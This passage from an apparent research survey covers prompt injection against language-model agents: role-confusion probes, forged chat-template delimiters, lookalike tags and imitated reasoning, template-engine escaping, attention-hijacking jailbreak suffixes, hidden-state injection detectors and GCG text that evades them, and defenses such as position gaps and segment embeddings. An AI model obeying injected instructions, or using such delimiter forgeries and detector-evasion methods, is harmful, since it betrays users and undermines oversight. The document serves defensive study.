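With correct tags, the user's messages scored 3% for CoTness and the model's replies scored 5%, so the probe could tell the roles apart. But the reasoning text's CoTness score barely changed when the tags were removed, and it didn't change at all when they were replaced with false ones. Even inside user tags, the reasoning text scored only 2% for Userness. Because the probes were trained on neutral text, these results mean that a reasoning style has much the same effect on hidden states as a reasoning tag.

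A single conversation is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models. This time they put everything inside tool tags, as if a web page contained messages from a user. The table shows the scores for the user's messages:

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
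| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

In the middle column, text that sounded like a user scored 76% to 88% for Userness. These scores would be close to zero if the tags alone determined them.

Position had a similar effect for the system role. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the 100th token. In GPT-OSS-20B, the inserted prompt's probability of being system text was about 5%, while untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100%. This matches the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, but in a model they had not trained.

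### Role confusion and successful attacks

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Userness predicts the success of a prompt injection. They asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-20B to summarize Wikipedia pages in which they had hidden a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different pieces of text. Some of these attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to a tool, and some gave no source. They measured Userness only on the words of the command.

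Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. False claims about the user made up 24% of the surrounding texts but all of the top 5% by Userness. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the claimed role, so the probe was not just detecting these claims. In that analysis, raising Userness by 10 percentage points multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

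The researchers also found that attacks with imitation reasoning succeeded much more often than ordinary attacks, unless they reworded the imitation in a plainer style.

Ye and colleagues conclude that role boundaries exist in the prompt format but disappear inside the model, so current defenses must depend on memorizing attacks. The results do show that a false statement about the source of a command can change how a model represents it. So in the email example, a tool tag would not stop the attacker's sentence from resembling a user request.

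### Limits of the probes

The measurements don't fully support the conclusion that role boundaries dissolve. The probes are linear, so they could miss a role stored in another form. The researchers also tested them on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A larger model, or one trained differently, may represent roles more reliably.

High probabilities can also make a tag's effect look small. In GPT-OSS-20B, changing the tags from user to tool lowered Userness from 99.7% to 87.6%, which means the odds fell from about 332:1 to about 7:1. This calculation is rough because the scores are averages over many tokens, but it suggests the tag had a considerable effect. In GPT-OSS-120B, the odds fell only from about 7.5:1 to 5.8:1.

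The scores show which cue is stronger in the directions the probe learned, but the tag may still be readable in other directions. Researchers could test this by training a new probe on messages that all sound like a user, half of them under user tags and half under tool tags. If the probe could distinguish the two groups, the model would have kept information about the tag despite the style.

The way Ye and colleagues checked their probes may also favor probes that respond to style. They accepted a probe only if it identified roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, where style and tags agree. A probe that responds strongly to style would pass easily.

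Putting a whole conversation inside tool tags is also an extreme case. In 100 attacks on GPT-OSS-20B that hid commands in web pages, the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, which is closer to ambiguity about the role than to confusion. Most ordinary injections on this model also failed, with 26% succeeding in a test without imitation reasoning.

Most importantly for delimiters, the probes do not show what information the tags' own hidden states contain. An opening tag includes the name of the role, so its hidden state probably identifies the role, at least in the early layers. But in GPT-OSS-20B, the same end-of-message token closes both the user's messages and the model's reasoning, so any difference by role in its hidden state would have to come from earlier tokens. If there were such a difference, later tokens could get the role from the closing delimiter, even if the words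 of the message suggested the wrong one.

### Models that mark their own messages

There is some evidence that closing delimiters do this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only the tags differed. They tested 25 open models, using 150 texts. In 13 of the models, the hidden states of the assistant version stood apart from the other two, which stayed close together. They describe this with the approximation

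**h** ≈ **c** + a**u** + **e**

where **c** represents the content of the message, **u** is a mark for the model's own messages, and **e** is everything else. The number *a* is 1 for an assistant message and 0 for the others.

Seven models could also report the difference. When asked who had written a message, Qwen3.8 27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 if the message had an assistant tag, and at most 0.07 if it had another tag. GPT-OSS-20B could do this too, after reasoning. So the tags affect how GPT-OSS-20B identifies a speaker, even though Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed them. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues kept the wording the same and did not test messages whose style conflicted with the tag.

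They also ran a causal test on six of the models, one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions that best separated assistant messages from user messages. When they gave an assistant message the values of a user message along these directions, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in every case. The opposite change made the models claim some of the user's messages, though the size of this effect varied greatly. Changing the values along eight random directions had much less effect.

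In the Qwen and GPT-OSS models, later computation read the mark mainly from the tokens that close the message. These delimiters therefore act as hubs for information about the speaker, and the role probes could not have detected this.

The result is less reassuring for prompt injection, because an assistant needs to distinguish user messages from tool messages. Li and colleagues did not test tool messages, and the tags for the two outside roles they did test, user and system, had much weaker effects. In Qwen3.8 27B, the difference between assistant and user messages stayed almost the same size from the first third of the message to the last, while the difference between user and system messages shrank by half. A model's activations may therefore reliably separate its own messages from others but poorly distinguish the other roles.

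### Seeing an attack and obeying it anyway

Other studies suggest that models often detect an injected instruction and still follow it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether an agent's latest tool result contained an attack. The probes read the hidden state just after the assistant tag, before the model wrote anything. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, they scored 0.93 to 0.98 on new attacks, tasks and system prompts, where 0.5 is chance.

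The researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same data they tested on, so the scores are slightly optimistic. But the probes also scored 0.999 for Qwen3 8B and 0.992 for Gemma 4 31B on attacks that another model had revised until they succeeded. The probes could therefore detect an attack from these models' activations even when the models obeyed it.

Detecting an attack is different from identifying who wrote it. Dong and colleagues found nearly the same attack signal in two base models before chat training, with scores of 0.964 and 0.945. They used a plain-text format without special chat tokens, so detecting an attack does not require trained role tags. Still, at least one chat-trained model can connect an instruction to its source when prompted. The probability Qwen3 8B assigned to the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond predicted attacks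 with a score of 0.947.

Dong and colleagues examined Qwen3 8B's written reasoning in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an attack. Gupta and Tembey (2026) report in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that in 47.0% of these turns the reasoning identified the risk but the model did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not mention the risk.

Dong and colleagues then inserted a short warning into a model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an attack. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this lowered the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3 8B and from 34.6% to 0.0% for Qwen3.5 27B. The models could resist the attacks but often did not act on the signal without the warning.

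Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, compared several internal signals on 2,000 attacks for each of two models. They adapted the role probes to measure how much the untrusted text resembled a system message. They also used an attention measure, which rises when the end of the prompt attends less to the trusted task, and a probe that detects the presence of an injection. The scores show how well each signal separates attacks from harmless prompts:

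| Signal | Qwen3.6 35B, successful attacks | Qwen3.6 35B, failed attacks | Gemma 4 26B, successful attacks | Gemma 4 26B, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the system role | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Injections were easiest to detect in attacks that failed, perhaps because models are better at rejecting attacks they clearly recognize. Role confusion was more apparent in attacks that succeeded, as Ye and colleagues would predict, but attention separated these attacks from harmless prompts even better than role confusion did.

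The successful attacks also had different wording, which confounds the comparison. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks contained an added sentence that presented the attacker's instruction as authoritative. That sentence may have both made the text resemble a system message and made the attack work.

Models' written reasoning shows that they can fail to obey instructions at different stages. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) examined whether three reasoning models noticed the relevant instructions, ranked them correctly and then followed their own decision. In tests with protected information, Qwen3.6 35B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed less often, and mostly after reasoning correctly. In one example, a model noted that it must not reveal an access code and then included the code in its reply.

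The distance between instructions also mattered. The researchers told Gemma 4 31B in the system prompt to answer only in English, and a user later asked for a reply in French. With one unrelated exchange between the two instructions, the model followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. It could still detect the conflict almost perfectly when asked about it directly. A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect its internal computation, but this last result does not depend on that reasoning.

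Role confusion is therefore an incomplete explanation of prompt injection. Tracking who is speaking more accurately would remove one cause of failure, but the model would still have to use that information when deciding what to do.

### Does role confusion cause attacks to succeed?

The rise from 2% to 70% is a correlation, and a probe can predict behavior from features that don't cause it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found an example in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted with 97% accuracy whether the system or the user would win a conflict, compared with 80% for predictions from simple facts about the prompt. But on a smaller set of conflicts, shifting the model's hidden states along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system only from 13.2% to 15.6%. A different direction, the average of four probes for particular conflicts,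 raised it to 53.0%.

Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, repeated part of the role confusion study on GPT-OSS-20B with 16 harmful requests. Attacks with imitation reasoning succeeded 75% of the time, and 25% when the imitation was in a plainer style. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction did not noticeably change these rates. But neither did pushing them along a direction designed to separate successful attacks from refused ones, so the method may have been too weak to detect a causal effect.

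Mogford then used activation patching to replace the hidden states of the imitation with those of the plainer version. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Two other observations count against role confusion as the cause. About 95% of the difference between the two styles' hidden states was outside the probe's role directions, and the probe no longer predicted success among attacks in the same style. Neither is decisive, because the remaining 5% could be what matters and 16 requests is a very small sample.

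A co-author of the original study replied to Mogford that the probe measures role confusion without necessarily finding the direction that controls it. The causal argument rests instead on the experiment with the fixed command. The attack's success could not have caused userness, because the researchers measured userness before the model replied. Any hidden cause of both would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about the source, and affect obedience. The co-author argued that anything that did all this would be the role itself or part of it.

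Economists call this argument the instrumental variable method. It works only if the text around the command affects success only through role confusion. That text could also make the command more noticeable, or suggest that the web page has ended and a new task has begun. Such effects might also raise Userness, since users often set new tasks. Whether to count these effects as part of the user role is partly a question of definition.

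Changing the model's hidden states while leaving the text alone provides stronger evidence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average difference between a command's hidden states after a false claim that it came from the user and after a false claim that it came from a tool gives a direction from tool to user. Adding this direction to the hidden states of a command labeled as tool text raised attack success from almost 0% to nearly 80%, with 50 attempts at each strength. Shifting the hidden states of a command labeled as user text in the opposite direction lowered success to almost zero. This supports the view that the model's representation of the source affects whether the attack succeeds, at least in this model and for this attack. But the direction contains everything that differed between the two claims, so it may also change how strongly the model reads the words as a command.

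## What can an attacker gain from forging delimiters or from what they encode?

An attacker who controls an email can put the application's real delimiters into it, use lookalikes, or imitate the kind of text that a trusted role usually contains. The attacker can also leave the delimiters unchanged and try to change the information they encode. These four attacks exploit different weaknesses, so a defense against one may not work against another.

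| Route | What the model receives | What fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real delimiter | The same reserved token that the chat template uses | The tokenizer or the software around it | Strong that software allows it, limited on how much it helps an attack |
| Lookalike | Ordinary tokens that resemble a delimiter | The boundary the model has learned | Good, but the effect varies greatly between models |
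| Imitated text | Text in the style of a trusted role | The model's perception of roles | Good, mostly from a few open models |
| Changed state | Genuine delimiters whose hidden states the attacker's text has altered | The model's use of those states | Good for refusal in small models, lacking for injections into agents |

### Real delimiters in untrusted text

The email in the earlier example could contain the characters of the end-of-message token and the user role tag, followed by the sentence about the bank statement. If the tokenizer converts these characters into reserved tokens, the model receives the same input as if the tool's message had ended and the user had written a new one. Training cannot fully solve this problem, because the forged message has the same format as a real one and only the content of the request can reveal the attack.

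Most software for open models lets users forge delimiters. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examined 256 chat models from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. Every tokenizer converted some string in a user's message into a reserved token, and 99.6% also did so through the standard function that applies the chat template. The setting that turns off this conversion covers only tokens that the model's files mark as special, and 56.2% of the models had at least one control token without that mark.

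*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found the same weakness in version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a program for running open models on one's own servers. Six chat and tool markers reached the model as reserved tokens, whether they came from a user's message or a tool result. Some hosted services avoid the problem by rejecting messages that contain these markers.

These findings show what the software lets through, but not how much a real delimiter adds to an attack. Measuring that requires giving a model the same characters once as a reserved token and once as ordinary text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* makes this comparison and reports that models weight the two differently.

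### Forged templates against agents

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested forged role tags on agents. They put the attacker's instruction in a tool result, either as plain text or inside the target model's own system and user tags. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged tags | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
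| Qwen3 235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |

In another version, the tool result contained an invented conversation in which the user seemed to approve the attacker's request. With the speakers' names in plain text, the attack succeeded 7.7% of the time on InjecAgent and 20.0% on AgentDojo, averaged over the six models. With forged role tags around the same conversation, the averages rose to 52.3% and 39.0%. The wording was the same, so the increase must have come from the tags.

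Chang and colleagues used the models through online services, which may have converted the tags into reserved tokens or left them as ordinary text, so we can't clearly attribute the success rates to either route. On InjecAgent, attacks on GLM-4.5 succeeded 57.2% of the time with its own template but at most 0.3% of the time with any of six other models' templates. We would expect this gap if the tags worked only as reserved tokens, but GLM-4.5 may simply be more familiar with its own template.

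The attack on Kimi K2 depended less on using the model's own template. Llama 4's template raised the attack's success rate from 15.6% to 40.4%. Other models' templates also worked on some commercial models whose own templates are secret. On InjecAgent, Qwen's template raised the rate from 9.6% to 31.7% for GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on AgentDojo, no template raised Gemini's rate of 8.2% by more than about two points, and several lowered it.

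Attacks tended to succeed more often when the forged template was similar to the target's own. To measure similarity, Chang and colleagues averaged a model's final hidden states over all of a template's role tags, then compared the directions of the resulting vectors across templates. Templates that look similar to a person may not be similar by this measure. When they rewrote the tags with Unicode characters that look almost identical, the success rate on AgentDojo fell to 17.5% for Qwen3, 0.3% for GPT-OSS and 1.5% for Llama 4, about the same as for plain text.

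### Template engines and HTML escaping

An application can also let forged delimiters through before the tokenizer runs. Many developers write a prompt as fixed text with slots, and a program called a template engine fills the slots with documents or messages. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit. Handlebars was designed for web pages. Its normal slots escape HTML by replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes, so that a browser displays the characters instead of treating them as page structure. Another kind of slot inserts the text unchanged.

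HTML escaping disables a forged delimiter only if the delimiter contains characters with a special meaning in HTML. It rewrites angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or hash marks. It therefore alters every marker in OpenAI's ChatML, Llama 3's template and XML, but none in Markdown headings or in prompts that label the speakers "Human:" and "Assistant:". Llama 2's template uses both angle and square brackets, so escaping leaves a third of its markers unchanged.

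Rashidi tested the effect on attacks in 16 scenarios, including customer support, code review and translation. Each prompt contained a secret, a legitimate task and a document that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried either to make the model abandon the task and print a code word, or to make it reveal the secret. Together with harmless controls, the four models and three repetitions gave 5,760 trials. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini printed the code word:

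| Forged markers | Markers that survive escaping | Success, unescaped | Success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction only) | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Human and Assistant labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 56% | 12% |
| XML | 0% | 94% | 75% |

Escaping lowered the attack's success rate only for markers that it changes. Each rate comes from 16 scenarios with three nearly identical runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The attack with no forged markers succeeded 88% of the time, so this model often followed instructions in the document without any confusion about roles. The rows are not directly comparable because the developer's instructions used the same family of markers as the attack. The low rate for ChatML may mean that its markers made the model follow the developer's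 instructions more closely.

Across marker types, escaping reduced the code-word attack's success rate from 68% to 54% for GPT-4o mini, from 97% to 91% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% for GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attack with or without escaping, so the model mattered far more than the slot. Getting a model to reveal the secret was harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 50% of trials when the instruction had unescaped Llama 3 markers, and in 35% when the markers were escaped or absent.

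Rashidi sent each finished prompt as a single user message, so the models received the delimiters as ordinary text that only resembled reserved tokens. Rashidi expects escaping to make a bigger difference in software that converts delimiter strings left in the prompt into reserved tokens, but did not test this.

### What filtering achieves

A filter like StruQ's can block real delimiters by deleting every reserved string from untrusted text. *Nameless Tokenization* instead proposes a defense inside the tokenizer, meant to prevent forgery without losing any text. Neither approach stops the model from responding to ordinary tokens that resemble a delimiter.

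Chang and colleagues examined this weakness by randomly changing 10% of the characters in the forged tags, so that a filter for exact strings would miss them. On all three models they tested, attacks with the altered tags still succeeded more often than attacks in plain text. Part of this effect may come from tags that stayed intact, which a filter would have caught. If each character had an independent 10% chance of changing, a 12-character marker would stay intact about 28% of the time.

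They also tried common defenses on Qwen3 and Grok-3. Even with delimiters around the tool results or a repetition of the user's request, forged templates succeeded more often than plain-text attacks with no defense. Two programs that scan text for injections lowered the success rates. But when they find an attack, they remove the whole tool result, including the information the agent needs, so the agents completed fewer of their users' tasks.

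### Imitating a role without its delimiters

A delimiter filter has nothing to remove if the attacker only imitates the style of a trusted role. The best evidence that such attacks work comes from research on role confusion. Gupta and Tembey report one result from this research, on 626 attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning. The success rate rose from 9% among the attacks that the role probe scored as least like reasoning to 90% among those it scored as most like reasoning.

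Simple claims of authority can work too. When Gupta and Tembey added the authoritative sentence to failed attacks on Gemma 4 26B, they got 234 successes, compared with 335 in the original set of 2,000. These numbers don't give a success rate for the added sentence, because they kept only the versions that worked.

Imitating delimiters can also make an attack less successful. On InjecAgent, the invented conversation with plain-text names succeeded about half as often as the ordinary plain-text attack, although on AgentDojo it succeeded about four times as often.

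### Changing what the template tokens gather

If a model bases a decision on a few hub tokens, such as the template tokens just before the reply, any earlier text that those tokens attend to could change the decision. This could happen even when every delimiter is genuine and in the right place.

There is good evidence that jailbreaks can work this way. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied jailbreaks that add gibberish generated by GCG after a harmful request. When they blocked the final template tokens from attending to the gibberish in 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B, almost all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking the opening words of the reply from attending to the gibberish only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

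To check whether the template tokens mattered only because they led the model to start its reply with a word like "Sure", the researchers wrote an agreeable opening for the model's reply and repeated the test. Blocking the template tokens still stopped most of the suffixes more than 60% of the time.

They also tested whether the template tokens were enough to make an attack succeed. For 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks with the same harmful request, they copied what the template tokens had received through attention from the successful run into the failed one. The model then complied in most cases, even though its prompt still contained the failed attack.

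To measure how much each part of the prompt contributed, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated

D(T) = (Σ_{i ∈ T} y_i) · y / ‖y‖²

where y_i is the vector that token *i* contributes through attention to the last template token, *y* is the sum of these vectors over all tokens, and *T* is the part of the prompt in question. The contributions of all tokens add up to 1. GCG's gibberish contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more requests generally contributed more.

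The same finding suggested a defense. The researchers took the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2 2B, 16% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models lost at most about two percentage points on tests of knowledge and answer quality. The suffixes were not designed to get around this defense, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

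The value-swapping experiments by Leong and colleagues support the same conclusion about refusal. But both studies concern harmful requests from the user, so neither shows that instructions hidden in an email or web page can take control of a model this way.

### Do injected instructions act through the template tokens?

The closest test is in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each model a system prompt that limited it to answering questions about a fictional company's products, and tried to override that limit with user messages. When an attack succeeded, they replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with the average from runs in which the model had resisted.

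In Qwen3 4B, this replacement had little effect in the first half of the network but stopped about 92% of otherwise successful attacks at layer 24 of 36. Peak rates in the other models were somewhat lower, with the lowest at 77%. Differences between prompts don't fully explain the effect, because the replacement also raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93% for prompts that sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Replacing the state with the average from successful attacks left the rate almost unchanged, at 54%.

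However, this does not show that delimiters are hubs for injected instructions. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last token, so changing that token's state in the late layers could alter almost any decision. Wen and colleagues did not compare the last token with other positions in the prompt. The information might have reached it from the attacker's words without passing through any delimiter.

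Their results for indirect injection are mixed. They wrote 600 prompts with the attacker's instruction inside retrieved text. Replacing the last token's state with an average from these prompts stopped at most 43.3% of the successful attacks, and a random vector of the same size did equally well. In a separate set of 60 prompts, 44 attacks succeeded, and a replacement based on direct attacks stopped 95.5% of them. The average from the 600 prompts may have failed because those prompts covered 300 topics, which blurred the difference between obeying and resisting the attacker's instruction.

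The method failed in agent tests on Mistral 7B with poisoned tool results, where replacing the last token's state was no more effective than a random change at any layer. It was also much weaker when Qwen3 4B wrote out its reasoning, stopping at most 21% of attacks. Wen and colleagues suggest that such models make the decision over several generated tokens.

Some agent decisions depend on the end of the prompt. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used activation patching on pairs of requests, one calling for a tool and the other for a written analysis. In the early layers, the verb in the request determined whether the model called a tool. By layer 24, copying the hidden state of the prompt's last token was enough to produce a tool call for every test prompt. But all the requests came from the user, with no competing instruction from an attacker.

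No published study appears to have shown that an injected instruction takes control through a closing marker or the template tokens. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) offers a design that researchers could adapt. It compares the effects of patching the key words of an instruction, unrelated tokens as a control, and the last token of the prompt. For the email example, the experiment could have these steps:

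1. Collect pairs of emails with the same injected instruction and the same length, in which the surrounding text makes the attack succeed in one and fail in the other.
2. Run the agent on both emails and save all the hidden states.
3. Repeat the failed run, but replace the hidden states at a chosen set of positions *M*, in one or more layers, with those from the successful run.
4. Measure how often the agent now forwards the bank statement.

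The researchers would repeat this with *M* set to the words of the instruction, the period after them, the closing marker, the end-of-message token and the assistant role tag. They would test the last token separately, because every decision must pass through it. As controls, they could patch the same number of ordinary tokens or use states from another failed attack.

If patching only the closing marker's state made the attack succeed, that state must have carried something that made the instruction more effective. To test whether successful attacks depend on this route, the researchers could block the marker and the template tokens from attending to the email. If the attacks still succeeded, later tokens were probably attending directly to the attacker's words.

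### Detecting injections from hidden states and attention

Developers can also use the template tokens for defense, as Dong and colleagues did with their probes. They compared several positions in two Qwen models and found the signal of an attack strongest and most consistent near the assistant role tag. The signal became less reliable after the model wrote a tool call.

A probe at this position needs little training data. Trained on 256 examples, a probe for Qwen3 8B scored 0.909 on new kinds of attack, tasks and system prompts. The probe also makes other defenses less disruptive. Adding a warning to Qwen3 8B's reasoning at every step lowered its success on harmless tasks from 65.6% to 54.3%. Using the probe's output to decide whether to add the warning raised success to 69.1%, and attacks succeeded about as rarely as with a warning at every step.

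Gupta and Tembey's comparison covered five methods of detection. Their scores on all the attacks, successful and failed together, are much less consistent than those from the methods' original tests:

| Method | What it measures | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs of an injection in the last prompt token | 0.793 | 0.935 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | Signs of an injection in the state just before the reply | 0.836 | 0.683 |
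| Attention Tracker | Loss of attention to the trusted task at the end of the prompt | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| Role probe | Resemblance of untrusted text to a system message | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| J-lens | Attack-related concepts that the model could put into words | 0.811 | 0.711 |

The researchers had to adapt some methods to a common format, which may have lowered their scores. But the results show that a detector can miss the attacks that matter most, the ones that succeed. On Gemma, J-lens scored 0.788 on failed attacks and only 0.519 on successful ones, which is close to chance. The probe from Dong and colleagues did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.873 on Qwen and 0.855 on Gemma.

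*BASIS* (2026) uses separate probes to detect whether an injection is present and whether the model will obey it. Both probes measure how individual attention heads divide their attention between competing parts of the prompt. According to Gupta and Tembey, the probe for presence perfectly separated attacked prompts from clean ones in six models, but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained to predict success averaged 0.953. The method requires the developer's software to record which part of the prompt is instruction and which is data.

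*AlignSentinel* (2026) also uses attention, but aims to avoid blocking harmless instructions in untrusted text that agree with the user's task. It therefore distinguishes among instructions that conflict with the trusted one, instructions that agree with it, and text with no instruction. It argues that Attention Tracker discards information by averaging a few attention heads, and that a single threshold does not suit all kinds of input.

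Probes may also learn shortcuts. Gupta and Tembey cite one study in which detectors did much worse on data from sources they weren't trained on, and another in which a near-perfect score could have come from the length or position of the injected text. Dong and colleagues found signs of the same problem in probes trained on little data, but the performance gap between familiar and new attacks narrowed as they added more training data.

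A detector that does not rely on delimiters can still work when an attacker forges them. *Get my drift?* (2024) tested this with 500 examples in which the attacker's text included the delimiter and said that the data had ended. Its detector, which measures how a model's hidden states change after the model reads untrusted text, detected the injected instructions.

The attacker can target the detector instead. Wen and colleagues trained one on the last prompt token's hidden state at layer 24 of Qwen3 4B. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless prompts, it caught every ordinary attack. They then used GCG to find text that lowered the detector's score while the model still followed the attack's instructions, and the detector caught only 48% of these attacks. An ordinary text classifier had a lower detection rate, but it barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 60.0%. Using both would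 therefore catch some attacks designed to evade only the hidden-state detector.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in everyday use. If one email in a thousand contained an attack, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every real attack, even if the detector caught every attack. Blocking every flagged email would mostly block harmless ones. Adding a warning to the agent's reasoning instead would do less harm when the detector is wrong.

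## Can every token carry the mark of its source?

A delimiter marks a boundary only once. In a long email, the attacker's sentence may come thousands of tokens after the opening marker, and the model has to keep track of whether the text is still untrusted. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the delimiter's signal is likely to fade in long inputs because only a few tokens contain it.

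An alternative to delimiters is to mark every token with its source. The software that assembles a prompt already tracks which parts came from the developer, the user or an outside document, so it can pass the model a label for each token along with the text. The label changes the token's position number, its embedding (the vector it has before the first layer) or its hidden states. No text an attacker writes can change the label. Such labels have considerably reduced the success of attacks on small open models, although an attacker with the model's weights can still get past some of these defenses.

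### A gap in the position numbers

A model receives the position of each token as a number. Wang and colleagues, who found that models give special authority to whatever comes first, used these numbers to separate the roles. Their position-enhanced fine-tuning adds a fixed gap *d* to the position of every token from the user:

p′ = p for system text, and p′ = p + d for user text

Here is the effect on a short Llama 3 prompt when *d* is 512:

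| Token | Original position | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of the system's instruction | 7 | 7 |
| End-of-message token | 8 | 8 |
| Token that opens the user's header | 9 | 521 |
| The word "user" | 10 | 522 |
| Token that closes the header | 11 | 523 |
| First word of the user's message | 12 | 524 |

The order and spacing of the tokens within each message stay the same. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on their original harmless examples, choosing a gap of 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. These are the rates of correct responses to attacks:

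| Attack | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (Gandalf, summarizing) | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Extraction (Gandalf, ignoring instructions) | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Extraction (Tensor Trust) | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Granting access (Tensor Trust) | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap nearly doubled Llama's score on Tensor Trust extraction. But swapped training examples had raised the same score to 96% without any gap, so better data helped more than the gap did. The gap still helped when combined with the swapped examples, making the models less sensitive to extra sentences before the main instruction.

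The gap slightly reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks, from 98% to between 96% and 97%. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the gap.

However, position is a weak sign of source. Llama and Gemma encode positions so that attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. In the example, the gap increases the distance between the system's last word and the user's first word from 5 to 517, but two words in the same long document can be just as far apart. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues more generally that a token's position number does not identify its source.

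### Segment embeddings

Wu and colleagues instead add a learned vector to each token's embedding:

**x**_m = **e**_m + **s**_h(m)

Here **e**_m is the ordinary embedding of token *m*, and **s**_h(m) is the vector for its role (system, user, data or model output). BERT used similar vectors to distinguish two passages. In a model with embeddings of 4,096 entries, the four vectors add only about 16,000 parameters.

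The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B with and without these vectors and tested it on 17 handwritten attacks. These are the average attack success rates:

| Training data | Plain-text labels | Plain-text labels and segment embeddings | Reserved delimiters | Reserved delimiters and segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% |
| Including attacks | 10.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

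With ordinary training data, the segment embeddings helped only when the prompt also had reserved delimiters, and Wu and colleagues recommend using both. When the training data included attacks, reserved delimiters alone stopped almost every attack. The embeddings made more difference against attacks that put text at both the start and the end of the data, a pattern absent from the training examples. They lowered the average success rate of four such attacks from 17.1% to 9.7%. The quality of the model's answers hardly changed.

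Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o repeatedly revise an attack on Llama 3 8B. Segment embeddings lowered the attack's success rate from 60.1% to 42.8% after ordinary training, but only from 34.6% to 30.3% after training that included attacks. They helped very little against adaptive jailbreaks, where the models gave safe replies to at most 4% of 50 harmful requests. The researchers had not expected them to help, since the training data contained no jailbreaks.

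### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leave those of instructions unchanged:

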